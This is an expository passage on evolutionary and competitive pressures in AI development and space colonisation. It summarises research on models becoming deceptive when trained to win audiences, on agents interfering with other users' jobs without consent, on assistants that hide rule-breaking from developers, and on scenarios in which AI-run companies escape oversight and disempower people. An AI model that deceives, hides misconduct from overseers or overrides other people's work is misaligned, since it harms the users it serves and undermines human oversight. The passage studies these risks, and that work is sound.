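In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find Hendrycks's argument unconvincing as it stands. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more an intelligent planner directs it, the less reason there is to expect the selfish drives that evolved in wild animals. They compare AI development to domestication. A wolf that bites people may do well in the forest, but a breeder of family pets won't breed from a dog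 that bites. Even fierce competition between breeders can produce gentle dogs, because customers want them.

Boudry and Friederich agree, however, that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry (2025) also treats it as crucial to know whether a superintelligent computer had evolved through natural selection.

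Domestication also depends on what breeders can see. Breeders notice when an animal bites, but a customer may never learn that an AI adviser left out an inconvenient risk. Hendrycks notes that an AI can succeed by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Developers who correct only the rule-breaking they notice would select for assistants that hide it. In the example above, suppose developers catch and retrain half of the assistants that break rules openly, but only a tenth of those that hide it. The open rule-breakers die out, while the hidden ones settle at 40% of the population.

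Developers may choose badly even when they can see and control the traits they select for. Pugs often struggle to breathe because breeders selected for the flat faces buyers liked. Similarly, if people prefer an AI that flatters them, a developer could deliberately select for flattery.

Hendrycks needs to show that breaking rules is still profitable after fines and lost customers, and that rivalry will stop developers from rejecting a profitable but dangerous system. Boudry and Friederich need to show that developers can detect the traits they don't want, and will still choose which systems get copied once AI does much of the design work.

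### How faithful the copying has to be

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different doubt long before the present AI industry existed. His essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) answers Perry Metzger, who thought that selection was as hard to escape as gravity wherever competitors with limited resources pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replies that the amount of selection matters. According to a later summary on the forum LessWrong, large cumulative effects need all of the following:

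- substantial differences in a trait and in fitness, with a strong correlation between the two
- a correlation that persists over many generations
- accurate inheritance
- a continuing supply of new variation
- frequent births that replace a significant fraction of the population.

Copying accuracy matters because small errors add up. Suppose a successful design has 100 features and each copy gets any one feature right 99% of the time. Only about 37% of copies then have all 100, so the design needs about 2.7 copies, on average, to replace itself. If the accuracy is 99.99% per feature, 99% of copies are complete. A company that opens a subsidiary with new managers in another country is unlikely to come close to that accuracy.

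AI systems partly avoid this problem because software can be copied perfectly. But selection requires differences, and identical copies of a model have none. Differences arise when a developer trains a new model or a customer adapts an old one, and then the copying is less exact.

Hendrycks says that even loose resemblance between one version and the next is enough, since that is all the Price equation requires. He is right that an existing trait can become more common this way, but building a complicated new adaptation out of many small improvements takes the accurate, long-lasting inheritance that Yudkowsky describes. A willingness to break the law when nobody is looking may need only a change of instructions, and engineers already build complicated abilities by training, so the market may only have to select among existing traits. Yudkowsky's point is a stronger objection to the idea that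 competition between products would, on its own, produce an elaborate drive for self-preservation.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested whether AI models become less honest when developers train them to beat a competitor. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, takes its name from Alexander's essay. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

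For each item the model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts on the messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning" it learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to them. In "text feedback" it also learned to predict what each member of the audience had thought. Each task used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing. They compared the trained models with the originals and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

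In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points. Deception means product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
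|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

Deception rose in every row except the last, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour increased for both models but remained below 2%.

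El and Zou's best-known figures are relative increases, which make the changes look larger. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media, for example, rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. One method raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and its deceptive marketing by a relative 5.7%, while another raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by a relative 14.0%. The summary's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

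Most of the trained models' gains came from something other than the deception GPT-4o detected. After text feedback, 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches won, and would have won half the time without the misrepresentation, that would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. By the same calculation, detected deception accounts for at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. A developer who discarded the messages GPT-4o flagged would have kept most of the advantage. Deception and success also don't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers.

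El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests that what persuades simulated customers also persuades real ones. But none of these people received the product, so they couldn't return it, post a bad review or avoid the seller next time. Buyers who can do these things might punish lies, or teach sellers to lie only about things buyers can't check.

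The experiment resembles one round of selection in which nobody tried to remove dishonest models. It supports Hendrycks's claim that competitive training can make models less honest without anyone intending it. To test the comparison with domestication, researchers would need to repeat the cycle many times, with developers who inspect each new model and lose money if they reject it.

### The production web

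El and Zou could point to particular false sentences. In a post from March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how humanity could die out without any one person or machine being mainly to blame. One of his stories goes like this:

1. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
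2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, because they make deals faster than people can. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. The companies stop using banks run by humans, and regulators can no longer follow what they do. Goods are very cheap, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone.
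5. People realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them.
6. Industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up. Governments may try to demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and the other countries relax their own rules or fall behind. All of these versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself, because fixing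 or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough.

Critics commenting on the post asked how the shareholders could end up with nothing. Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it does what the people it works for want. An aligned AI running a company could invest as much as its rivals and still hand over the proceeds when the owners asked. It would warn the board about what was coming and protect the oxygen supply at least as carefully as the electricity supply. So the critics think the AI systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary way, and that solving alignment would prevent most of the danger.

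They also think caring about people would be cheap. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of their returns and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, that owner's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so their share of total wealth is still 69% of what it was.

Critch replied that competition would push companies to give up supervision. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first consults the board regularly. The board then decides that these meetings slow the company down too much and orders the AI to act alone. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board accepts this. Every board would like the others to stop giving up control, but they fail to agree to do so. Critch regards alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it could slip a little each time a company gives up some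 control to keep pace.

The critics consider an AI that drifts steadily away from what its owners want a standard example of misalignment. They add that a few governments have enough economic and military power to force companies to slow down. If those governments had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to die, and the governments are few enough to reach an agreement. Critch replied that the changes might be too subtle to prompt negotiations, and put the chance of a race of this kind ending in human extinction at 10% or more.

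Much depends on how fast an unsupervised company could grow. Suppose two companies start at the same size and only one consults its board. If consulting lowers its annual growth rate by one percentage point, the other will be 99 times as large after about 460 years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate. If consulting lowers the rate by 100 points, the same gap opens in less than five years. The critics' savings example concerns only what people spend on themselves, so it doesn't show how much their supervision would delay a company.

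### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. It claims these institutions serve people reasonably well because they need people. Household spending is about 70% of the American economy, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Workers can strike, customers can take their money elsewhere, and a state that starves its population loses its soldiers and taxpayers.

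In one chain of their argument, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, faster and less heavily regulated. Young people then have less reason to spend years learning skills that a machine may soon have, which makes companies rely on AI even more. As wages shrink, the government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. It no longer needs its citizens' work, so it has less incentive to give them a say. Meanwhile, the companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. People might have used the state to protect their place in the economy, but they have lost influence over both.

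Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, while AI systems direct more and more of the economy towards ends unrelated to what people want. Bostrom considers this shrinking share a disaster even for people who are safe and rich. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues don't think that making each AI system obey its designers would be enough to prevent disempowerment.

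In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson raises the main objection, which is that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. Some people will own the companies and the computers, and can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, copying might drive those wages down to subsistence, as Hanson expects for uploads, and governments could tax whatever was left. The few dozen people who lead the largest countries and AI companies would know they were about to lose power if they had truthful AI advisers, and it is hard to see why they would let that happen. Davidson concludes that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

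Defenders of the argument answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, unlike someone who lives entirely on investments. A person can also own something in name without controlling it. For example, officials collect British taxes on behalf of the King, but he no longer decides how to spend them. Similarly, a ministry's AI systems might serve the ministry rather than the minister.

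The example of the King also supports the opposing view. English kings lost their power quickly enough to notice, and Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed. If the comparison holds, human owners would resist too, and the process would look more like an ordinary seizure of power by AI.

Davidson tried to construct a stronger version himself and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, competition selects among human beliefs as well as AI systems. About twenty companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but use some resources for worthless purposes of their own. Customers who don't mind this gain an advantage over those who do, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some prefer AI systems that play down the danger. People who still want the truth set up fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

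*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues, like similar accounts, assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs an argument, because households without wages would stop buying much of what AI companies sell. The process could stall unless governments gave people money or the companies found enough customers among themselves, as they do in Critch's production web.

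### One agent for each user

Both accounts assume that machines serving different people can produce a result that none of those people wanted. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this on a small scale with AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. They compared a single agent working for everyone with a team in which each user had an agent of their own. The requests competed for something scarce but left room for sensible compromises. There were 77 scenarios in four settings:

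- **A computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight allowance too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million units of AI output and had 100 million.
- **A software release.** Four programmers wanted to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline, but had only one or two machines to test them on.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full. To succeed, agents had to book the patient in time and find a new appointment for whoever they displaced.
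- **Group orders and bookings.** Between 4 and 16 people shared a food order, reservation or trip, and one of them had a particular request, such as eating early because of their medication.

The researchers used up to five models in each setting. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in the teams could message each other.

| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
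|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release | Value of accepted corrections, compared with the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| Orders and bookings | Particular requests honoured | About twice the teams' rate | – |

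Teams that couldn't send messages did even worse with the computing budget, scoring 7% and 2%. But in the clinic, teams without messaging usually did at least as well as the others, perhaps because their agents could still read shared notes about the patients.

Many of these failures had little to do with greed. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, users' agents almost always sent the particular request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent often paid without having received it. More than half of the Claude teams also made at least one unsupported claim about a person, according to Opus 5, itself a Claude model. The researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones.

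Some agents did compete ruthlessly. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than those of the same scenario without it, possibly because an agent was at least deciding which jobs mattered. A buyer who looked only at the total score might therefore prefer agents that interfere.

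Paliskara and colleagues could often improve the teams' performance without handing everything to one agent. With the computing budget, they added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to put valuable jobs first. Teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent. In the software release, Opus 5 teams needed only to know the order of priorities. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's. For the group orders, adding a leader made little difference, but blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages helped. When the researchers retried failed orders with this block, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they retried without it.

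These remedies are closer to Artir's small, specific rules than to Alexander's all-powerful gardener, but the researchers could impose them on every agent at once. Paliskara and colleagues warn that where people's agents simply run into each other, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader.

AI agents may also fail in the opposite way from Alexander's fish farmers, who overuse their lake. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups that leave part of a shared resource unused even when they have evidence that more is available. The effect of sharing that evidence, rather than withholding it, varied widely. For one model, it ranged from about one job fewer to about three and a half more, depending on the set-up.

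Each run of *Worse Together* covered a single night, morning or booking. The agents had no reputation to protect, and users who got a poor result couldn't switch to another agent. Repeated dealings might improve matters, as they did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, where students contributed more when their groups stayed together. But if users kept switching to whichever agent won the most for them, the agents that shut down other people's jobs could become the most common.

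The teams in these experiments were usually worse at their task than single agents, so a buyer would have a reason to prefer a single agent. Paliskara and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 study by Shen and others in which teams of agents in simulated consulting and software firms were more effective but less aligned than single agents. A firm under pressure from its rivals would be tempted to use such a team.

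## Hanson's model of a race to colonise space

A government can inspect, fine or shut down a company whose AI agents interfere with other people's work, but it would have far less power over settlers a hundred light-years away. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what such settlers would do if nobody could restrain them. The cosmic commons is the matter and energy in space that nobody yet owns. Hanson concluded that a long enough race to claim it would leave the frontier to colonists who put staying at the front above everything else.

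Hanson wrote the paper to help in the search for aliens, where astronomers had mostly relied on intuition about what advanced civilisations would want. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonise the galaxy. Hanson let colonists start with a wide range of aims and asked which of them would end up at the frontier. The two arguments are compatible because the selection Sagan and Newman describe happens before anyone leaves home, so a peaceful society could launch the first ships and still have ruthless descendants through the later selection among settlers that Hanson describes.

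### What the model assumes

In the model, colonists travel in "seeds". These land at "oases" such as stars, build up a colony from local materials and launch seeds of their own. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter for general readers, suggests that a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. Between them, the two works assume that:

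1. Nothing travels faster than light.
2. An empty star system goes to whoever lands first, because nobody can enforce an earlier claim against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.
3. Technology has stopped improving, and all colonists have much the same technology.
4. Colonists settle in different ways, and their descendants mostly do as they did.
5. The wave of colonisation has lasted for many generations without central control.
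6. Seeds can't reliably cross the whole region in one flight, so colonists stop along the way to build more.

The third assumption is compatible with today's rapid invention because Hanson is looking about a million years ahead, by which time he expects engineers to have reached the limits set by physics.

### The growth equation

The model's central equation gives the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next place:

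G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) · A(b·x)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight |
| x | Distance each seed flies |
| v | Speed of the seeds, so x/v is the flight time |
| T | Time from one landing to the next, so T − x/v is how long colonists stay before launching |
| R | Resources available for seeds after a stay of that length, once the colony has paid for its launch site |
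| h | Hardness, or how well a seed withstands the flight |
| C | Cost of one more seed, which depends on its speed and hardness |
| A | Number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive, on average |
| b | How quickly the flight destroys seeds, which also depends on their speed and hardness |

Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that survive. If one seed in 100,000 completed the journey, a colony with enough resources for a million seeds would have ten survivors on average.

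The leading edge is the outermost part of the wave. A lineage that covers a distance x every T years advances at an average speed of x/T, which is slower than its ships fly because it also spends time building. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), which models how settlers might spread through the galaxy, similarly divides the distance by the flight time plus the time needed to build the next ship. It adds that stars carry their settlers along as they move, which could matter more than the ships if the ships were very slow.

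Hanson's condition for the leading edge is that colonists choose x, T, v and h to

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Faster colonists than these would lose more seeds than they replaced, and slower ones would fall behind.

### Why only one seed per colony survives

If the colonists at the front averaged two surviving seeds per colony, some of them could launch a little earlier, or fly a little farther, and still average more than one. Their descendants would multiply and pull ahead, so the original colonists would no longer be at the front. The same argument applies to any strategy with more than one survivor per colony. The only stable possibility is therefore G = 1, when colonists have no spare seeds left to give up for more speed.

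Therefore, on average, one seed from each colony at the leading edge survives, whether the colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. Hanson compares this to a plant that scatters thousands of seeds, one of which typically grows into a plant that scatters seeds of its own.

The result is exact only for a flat front moving through evenly spaced stars. A wave spreading from a single origin has more and more space to fill, so its colonists need slightly more than one survivor each, and Hanson expects them to slow down a little to achieve this.

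### When to leave

An example shows how selection acts on the length of a colony's stay. Suppose that each seed uses one unit of resources and flies at half the speed of light, and that the number still intact falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, every 10 light-years. A colony that launches N seeds can expect one to survive a flight of 10 · ln(N) light-years. If a colony has enough resources for a billion seeds after a stay of 200 years, that distance is about 207 light-years. The flight takes 414 years, so a full generation, including the stay, takes 614 years, and the wave moves at 207/614, or 0.337, of the speed of light.

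| Stay, in years | Seeds launched | Flight, in light-years | Years from landing to landing | Wave speed, as a fraction of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^3 | 69 | 238 | 0.290 |
| 200 | 10^9 | 207 | 614 | 0.337 |
| 300 | 10^12 | 276 | 853 | 0.324 |
| 400 | 10^13 | 299 | 999 | 0.300 |

Of these four strategies, selection favours leaving after 200 years. Waiting another century would give the colony a thousand times as many seeds, which would let it fly only a third farther. After 100,000 years, colonists who leave after 200 years are about 1,300 light-years ahead of those who leave after 300.

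The same trade-off applies to waiting a single year. Late in the second century, the colony is growing by about 15% a year. One more year's growth lets its seeds fly 1.4 light-years farther, but the wait and the longer flight take 3.8 years, during which the front moves 1.3 light-years, so waiting is just worthwhile. In the third century, growth drops to about 7% a year. An extra year then adds only 0.7 light-years to the flight, while the front moves 0.8, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. The break-even growth rate is about 11% a year.

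The first century's growth is also only 7% a year, but leaving then would mean missing the much faster growth to come. Hanson proves that if the same proportion of seeds are lost in each light-year of travel, colonists at the leading edge never launch until growth has begun to slow. He cautiously applies this to our solar system, where economic growth had been speeding up for much of history. If the first colonists behaved like those at the leading edge, they wouldn't leave in earnest until that trend had reversed.

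### The premium on sturdy seeds

Protecting seeds is extremely valuable on long flights. Suppose a colony launches a trillion seeds of the kind in the example, and one survives a flight of 276 light-years. If engineers made the seeds twice as hardy, so that their number fell by a factor of e every 20 light-years instead of every 10, a million would be enough for the same flight. Doubling their hardiness again would reduce the number to a thousand. In general, halving the rate of loss replaces A with its square root.

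A colony could therefore spend a million times as much on each of the sturdier seeds as on an ordinary one and still have one survivor. For the colonists who leave after 200 years, the break-even point is about 31,600 times as much. Most of a frontier colony's wealth might go into a few very expensive ships, leaving little for the people who built them.

These ratios depend on ships being lost at a constant rate. Sandberg (2018) finds that dust would cause such losses in *Space races*, a study of how fast an advanced civilisation could settle the universe. If a ship with cross-section σ travels a distance L through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, its chance of avoiding them all is e^(−σLρ), so the number of ships needed grows exponentially with distance. The rate would change if the ships passed through a dustier region or wore out with age.

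### Life at the leading edge

Hanson thinks life at the frontier would be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries. He doesn't expect colonists to build mansions, sculpt gas clouds or run computers the size of a solar system for their own amusement, because these would use resources that could make a colony grow faster or its ships fly farther. Colonists would exploit each system quickly, without caring what condition they left it in.

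All the colonists at the leading edge would behave in much the same way, because any with a slower strategy would already have fallen behind. They would prefer the same kinds of stars, stay for similar periods and launch similar numbers of ships. Hanson imagines groups building their identities around tiny differences in strategy that look trivial to us. Colonists would tolerate a high chance of losing any one ship, since such losses average out over a wide frontier, but they might be more careful about dangers that could destroy a whole region at once.

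Hanson says much less about the colonists' inner lives, their art or the size of their minds. A single ship might carry one mind, or the information needed to construct trillions. He thinks such colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives, just as he thinks the poor but hard-working uploads in his later work could. The model doesn't establish that the colonists would be conscious, and its growth equation doesn't depend on whether they are.

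Useful stars are much rarer outside the galaxy, so colonists near its edge would stay longer and build up resources before trying to cross intergalactic space. Small neighbouring galaxies would be valuable places to resupply.

### Falling behind

Most lineages would gradually fall behind the front, because their ships land late, fail or reach areas with only poor systems. In the 1998 model, colonists behind the front find fewer empty systems. They stay longer before launching, accept worse systems and put more resources into finding out which are still free. If they can't change how sturdy their ships are, each generation launches more ships at lower speeds.

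If the race had been intense, selection would have favoured colonists who never gave up after a setback. A lineage that fell behind through bad luck could catch up through good luck, but only if it kept trying. Hanson therefore expects stragglers to gamble, giving up a safe medium speed for a small chance of a very high one. They would spend little time on slow projects such as enclosing a star to collect its light.

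The 1998 paper takes its title from the region far behind the front, which would be left with abandoned colonies, wrecked ships and plenty of material that took too long to use, but little of whatever had supported rapid growth. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. A few systems would remain untouched. Each colony can launch only a limited number of ships, so once empty systems became rare enough, too few ships would find one to make the search worthwhile.

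A reader of an online mailing list asked what would burn, since colonists have no obvious way to destroy atoms such as phosphorus. Hanson (1999), in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, replied that colonists would use up the resources that let a seed grow quickly into a new launch site. If comets were better for this than asteroids, the wave would leave systems with many asteroids and few comets. Neither the 1998 paper nor the 2008 chapter estimates what fraction of a system's matter and energy would be lost. The wildfire metaphor suggests a large fraction, but the model also predicts vast unused reserves of starlight and gas.

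Slower colonists could come later and live on what the first wave left. Hal Finney, another member of the list, suggested a second wave that specialised in leftovers, and Hanson agreed that there might be a third and fourth too. The 1998 paper notes that a second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the first wave's volume if it were substantially slower than 79% of the first wave's speed, since volume grows with the cube of speed and 0.79³ is about 0.49. In the worked example, colonists who leave after 400 years move at 89% of the top speed. If they could live on the leftovers, they would reach about 70% of the first wave's volume, though the first wave would already have taken the best resources.

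### Colonists who stay

The 2008 chapter adds that a lineage can keep up with the front for a long time while leaving a tiny part of its resources to colonists who have stopped racing. If a few of these colonists stay in every system, every system soon becomes well developed. If they stay in only a few systems, they can later send ships to the abandoned ones around them. Regions that would have been dead and empty become "lively and full", in Hanson's words.

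Selection works against this generosity, but only weakly. Suppose each colony in the worked example leaves 1% of its resources for people who want to stay. It then launches 990 million ships instead of a billion, which shortens the flight by about a tenth of a light-year. After 100,000 years, its descendants are about five light-years behind those of a rival that left nothing, which is less than a lineage could lose by landing at one bad star.

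Even if the remaining materials supported only a thousand ships, a millionth of the number the first colony launched, about seven would survive a flight of 50 light-years. Repeated over many generations, that is easily enough for the settlers to refill the empty systems nearby.

The first colonists to develop a system would also be hard to remove. Hanson assumes defence dominance, meaning that it takes much less to hold resources than to seize them, because invaders would have to make a long flight as well as fight a battle. Who lived in a region long after the front had passed would therefore depend mostly on which leading-edge colonists had left people there and what those people wanted. Hanson thinks this could be fairly arbitrary, since the race wouldn't have selected for any particular way of staying put. Selection among the settlers might eventually favour some kinds over others, but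 he doesn't try to work out which.

This makes a ruthless frontier much less likely to result in a worthless universe. Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the front. If the people there descend from colonists who left a little behind for art or friendship, the race could shape the frontier without deciding how most resources are used. But if racing for thousands of generations had removed the colonists' wish to stay anywhere, the region behind the front could remain empty until slower colonists arrived.

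### The last chance to control colonists

The model applies only if colonists escape central control. Hanson points out that people already coordinate on a much larger scale than other animals, through markets and governments. If a stable government gave all colonists similar aims and made each of them prevent others from changing, colonisation could be as slow as that government wished.

Hanson thinks the critical period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. At first, the home civilisation has the advantage. While its economy or technology is advancing quickly, it can send later ships that are numerous or advanced enough to overrun anyone who left without permission. This advantage shrinks as growth and invention slow. Hanson thinks that once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and moving fast enough, the home civilisation could no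 longer prevent competition.

The figures from the worked example show how quickly pursuit becomes impractical. Suppose a government sends ships after a wave moving at 0.337 of the speed of light. Its ships fly at half the speed of light, as the colonists' ships do, and don't stop on the way.

| Head start, in years | Distance at which pursuers catch up, in light-years | Ships needed for one to arrive |
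|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 31,600 |
| 200 | 207 | 1 billion |
| 400 | 414 | 10^18 |

Every century of delay multiplies the number of ships by about 31,600. Stopping to build more wouldn't help, because no lineage that stops to build can move faster than the front already does. The government could keep pace only if its resources also grew 31,600-fold per century, or about 11% a year. Frontier colonists would choose to launch once growth at home fell below this same rate, so the government would be unable to catch them.

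Light-speed weapons would reach a target sooner than pursuing ships, but Hanson argues that distant targets can dodge them by moving unpredictably, since the attacker sees only where a ship used to be. Distance also weakens threats and rewards. A colonist has little reason to fear a punishment that may never arrive, or to work for a payment that would take centuries to collect.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a later essay on his blog, Hanson predicts that a world government strong enough to manage overpopulation, economic competition and drifting values would see independent colonies as a threat to that work. A single colony that escaped and kept expanding could undo the government's success everywhere else, so it might ban colonisation beyond some manageable distance. The ban would leave it at a great disadvantage if it ever met expanding aliens, but Hanson suspects that a danger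 perhaps a billion years away would matter little to it. One reader replied that even North Korea loses thousands of people a year to emigration, and asked what kind of tyranny could keep that number at zero forever.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* also argues that galactic governance has to be in place before interstellar colonisation begins, but for a different reason. Some technologies, such as self-replicating weapons, might let one colony destroy all the others. If 100,000 independent colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the risk would be about 10% per century. This argument doesn't require selection for ruthlessness, but it does require many colonies that nobody can supervise and weapons that no defence can stop. In Hanson's model, by contrast, settlers can usually hold their systems.

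### Which results survive without which assumptions

Hanson didn't claim that all his assumptions were likely to hold. He estimated at least a 5% chance that they would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Multiplied together, these minimums give an expected share of at least 0.25% of our descendants. He called the model's result his best guess about another part of the universe, and said he was neither recommending it nor warning against it.

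The conclusions depend on different assumptions:

| If this fails | What changes |
|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce claims to empty systems | Arriving first no longer secures a system, so the race loses its main purpose |
| Technology has stopped improving | Later ships may overtake earlier ones, and home may regain control |
| Descendants resemble their ancestors | A fast strategy doesn't persist long enough to take over the front |
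| There are many generations of settlement | The front still reflects the aims of the first colonists |
| Each light-year destroys the same share of seeds | The exact premium on hardness changes, but one seed per colony still survives |
| Stragglers keep trying to catch up | The region behind the front needn't be empty |
| Defence is much cheaper than attack | Early settlers may lose their systems to later arrivals |

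Improving technology could make an early start a mistake. Sandberg compares a ship that leaves at once with a faster one that leaves later. A 207-light-year flight takes 414 years at half the speed of light and 345 years at 0.6 of it, so colonists could wait for the faster ship and still arrive first if the wait was less than 69 years. Colonists who expected such improvements might all stay at home until progress stopped, which would give them more time to agree on rules.

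The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on the mailing list that if large regions organised themselves internally, pressure to race would apply only at their borders, and their interiors might remain relatively untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted this would last long, but said somebody would need to build a model to find out. Ten years later, he thought intense competition might select for groups that cooperated closely along their own path through space, keeping outsiders away and avoiding sending two ships to the same star. Cooperation within each group would still give the groups no reason to stop racing each other.

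In the 1998 model, Hanson also assumes that established colonies gain little by pooling the resources of neighbouring stars. He acknowledges that on Earth, economies of scale have recently helped people far from a frontier compete well against those on it. If the same were true in space, people in a rich, settled interior might build better ships than any poor colony at the edge, and would have less reason to fear falling behind.

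The mathematics has a gap when the rate of loss is exactly constant. A colonist who cares only about the average number of surviving descendants would then always fly past a crowded system to find an emptier one, and if everyone did that, nobody would ever land. Hanson calls this nonsensical and concludes that such indifference to risk is a poor assumption in this case. The problem concerns crowded regions behind the front, so it doesn't affect the argument that only one seed per colony survives at the leading edge.

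*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and several colleagues, keeps the idea of selection for expansion but drops the deserted region. It assumes that expanding civilisations permanently change how their territory looks, which fits a frontier with active settlements behind it better than one that leaves only exhausted territory. It also argues that, without coordination over very large distances, local failures rarely stop a process from spreading, because others continue it elsewhere. Even if only a tiny fraction of civilisations ever began expanding this way, they could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe.

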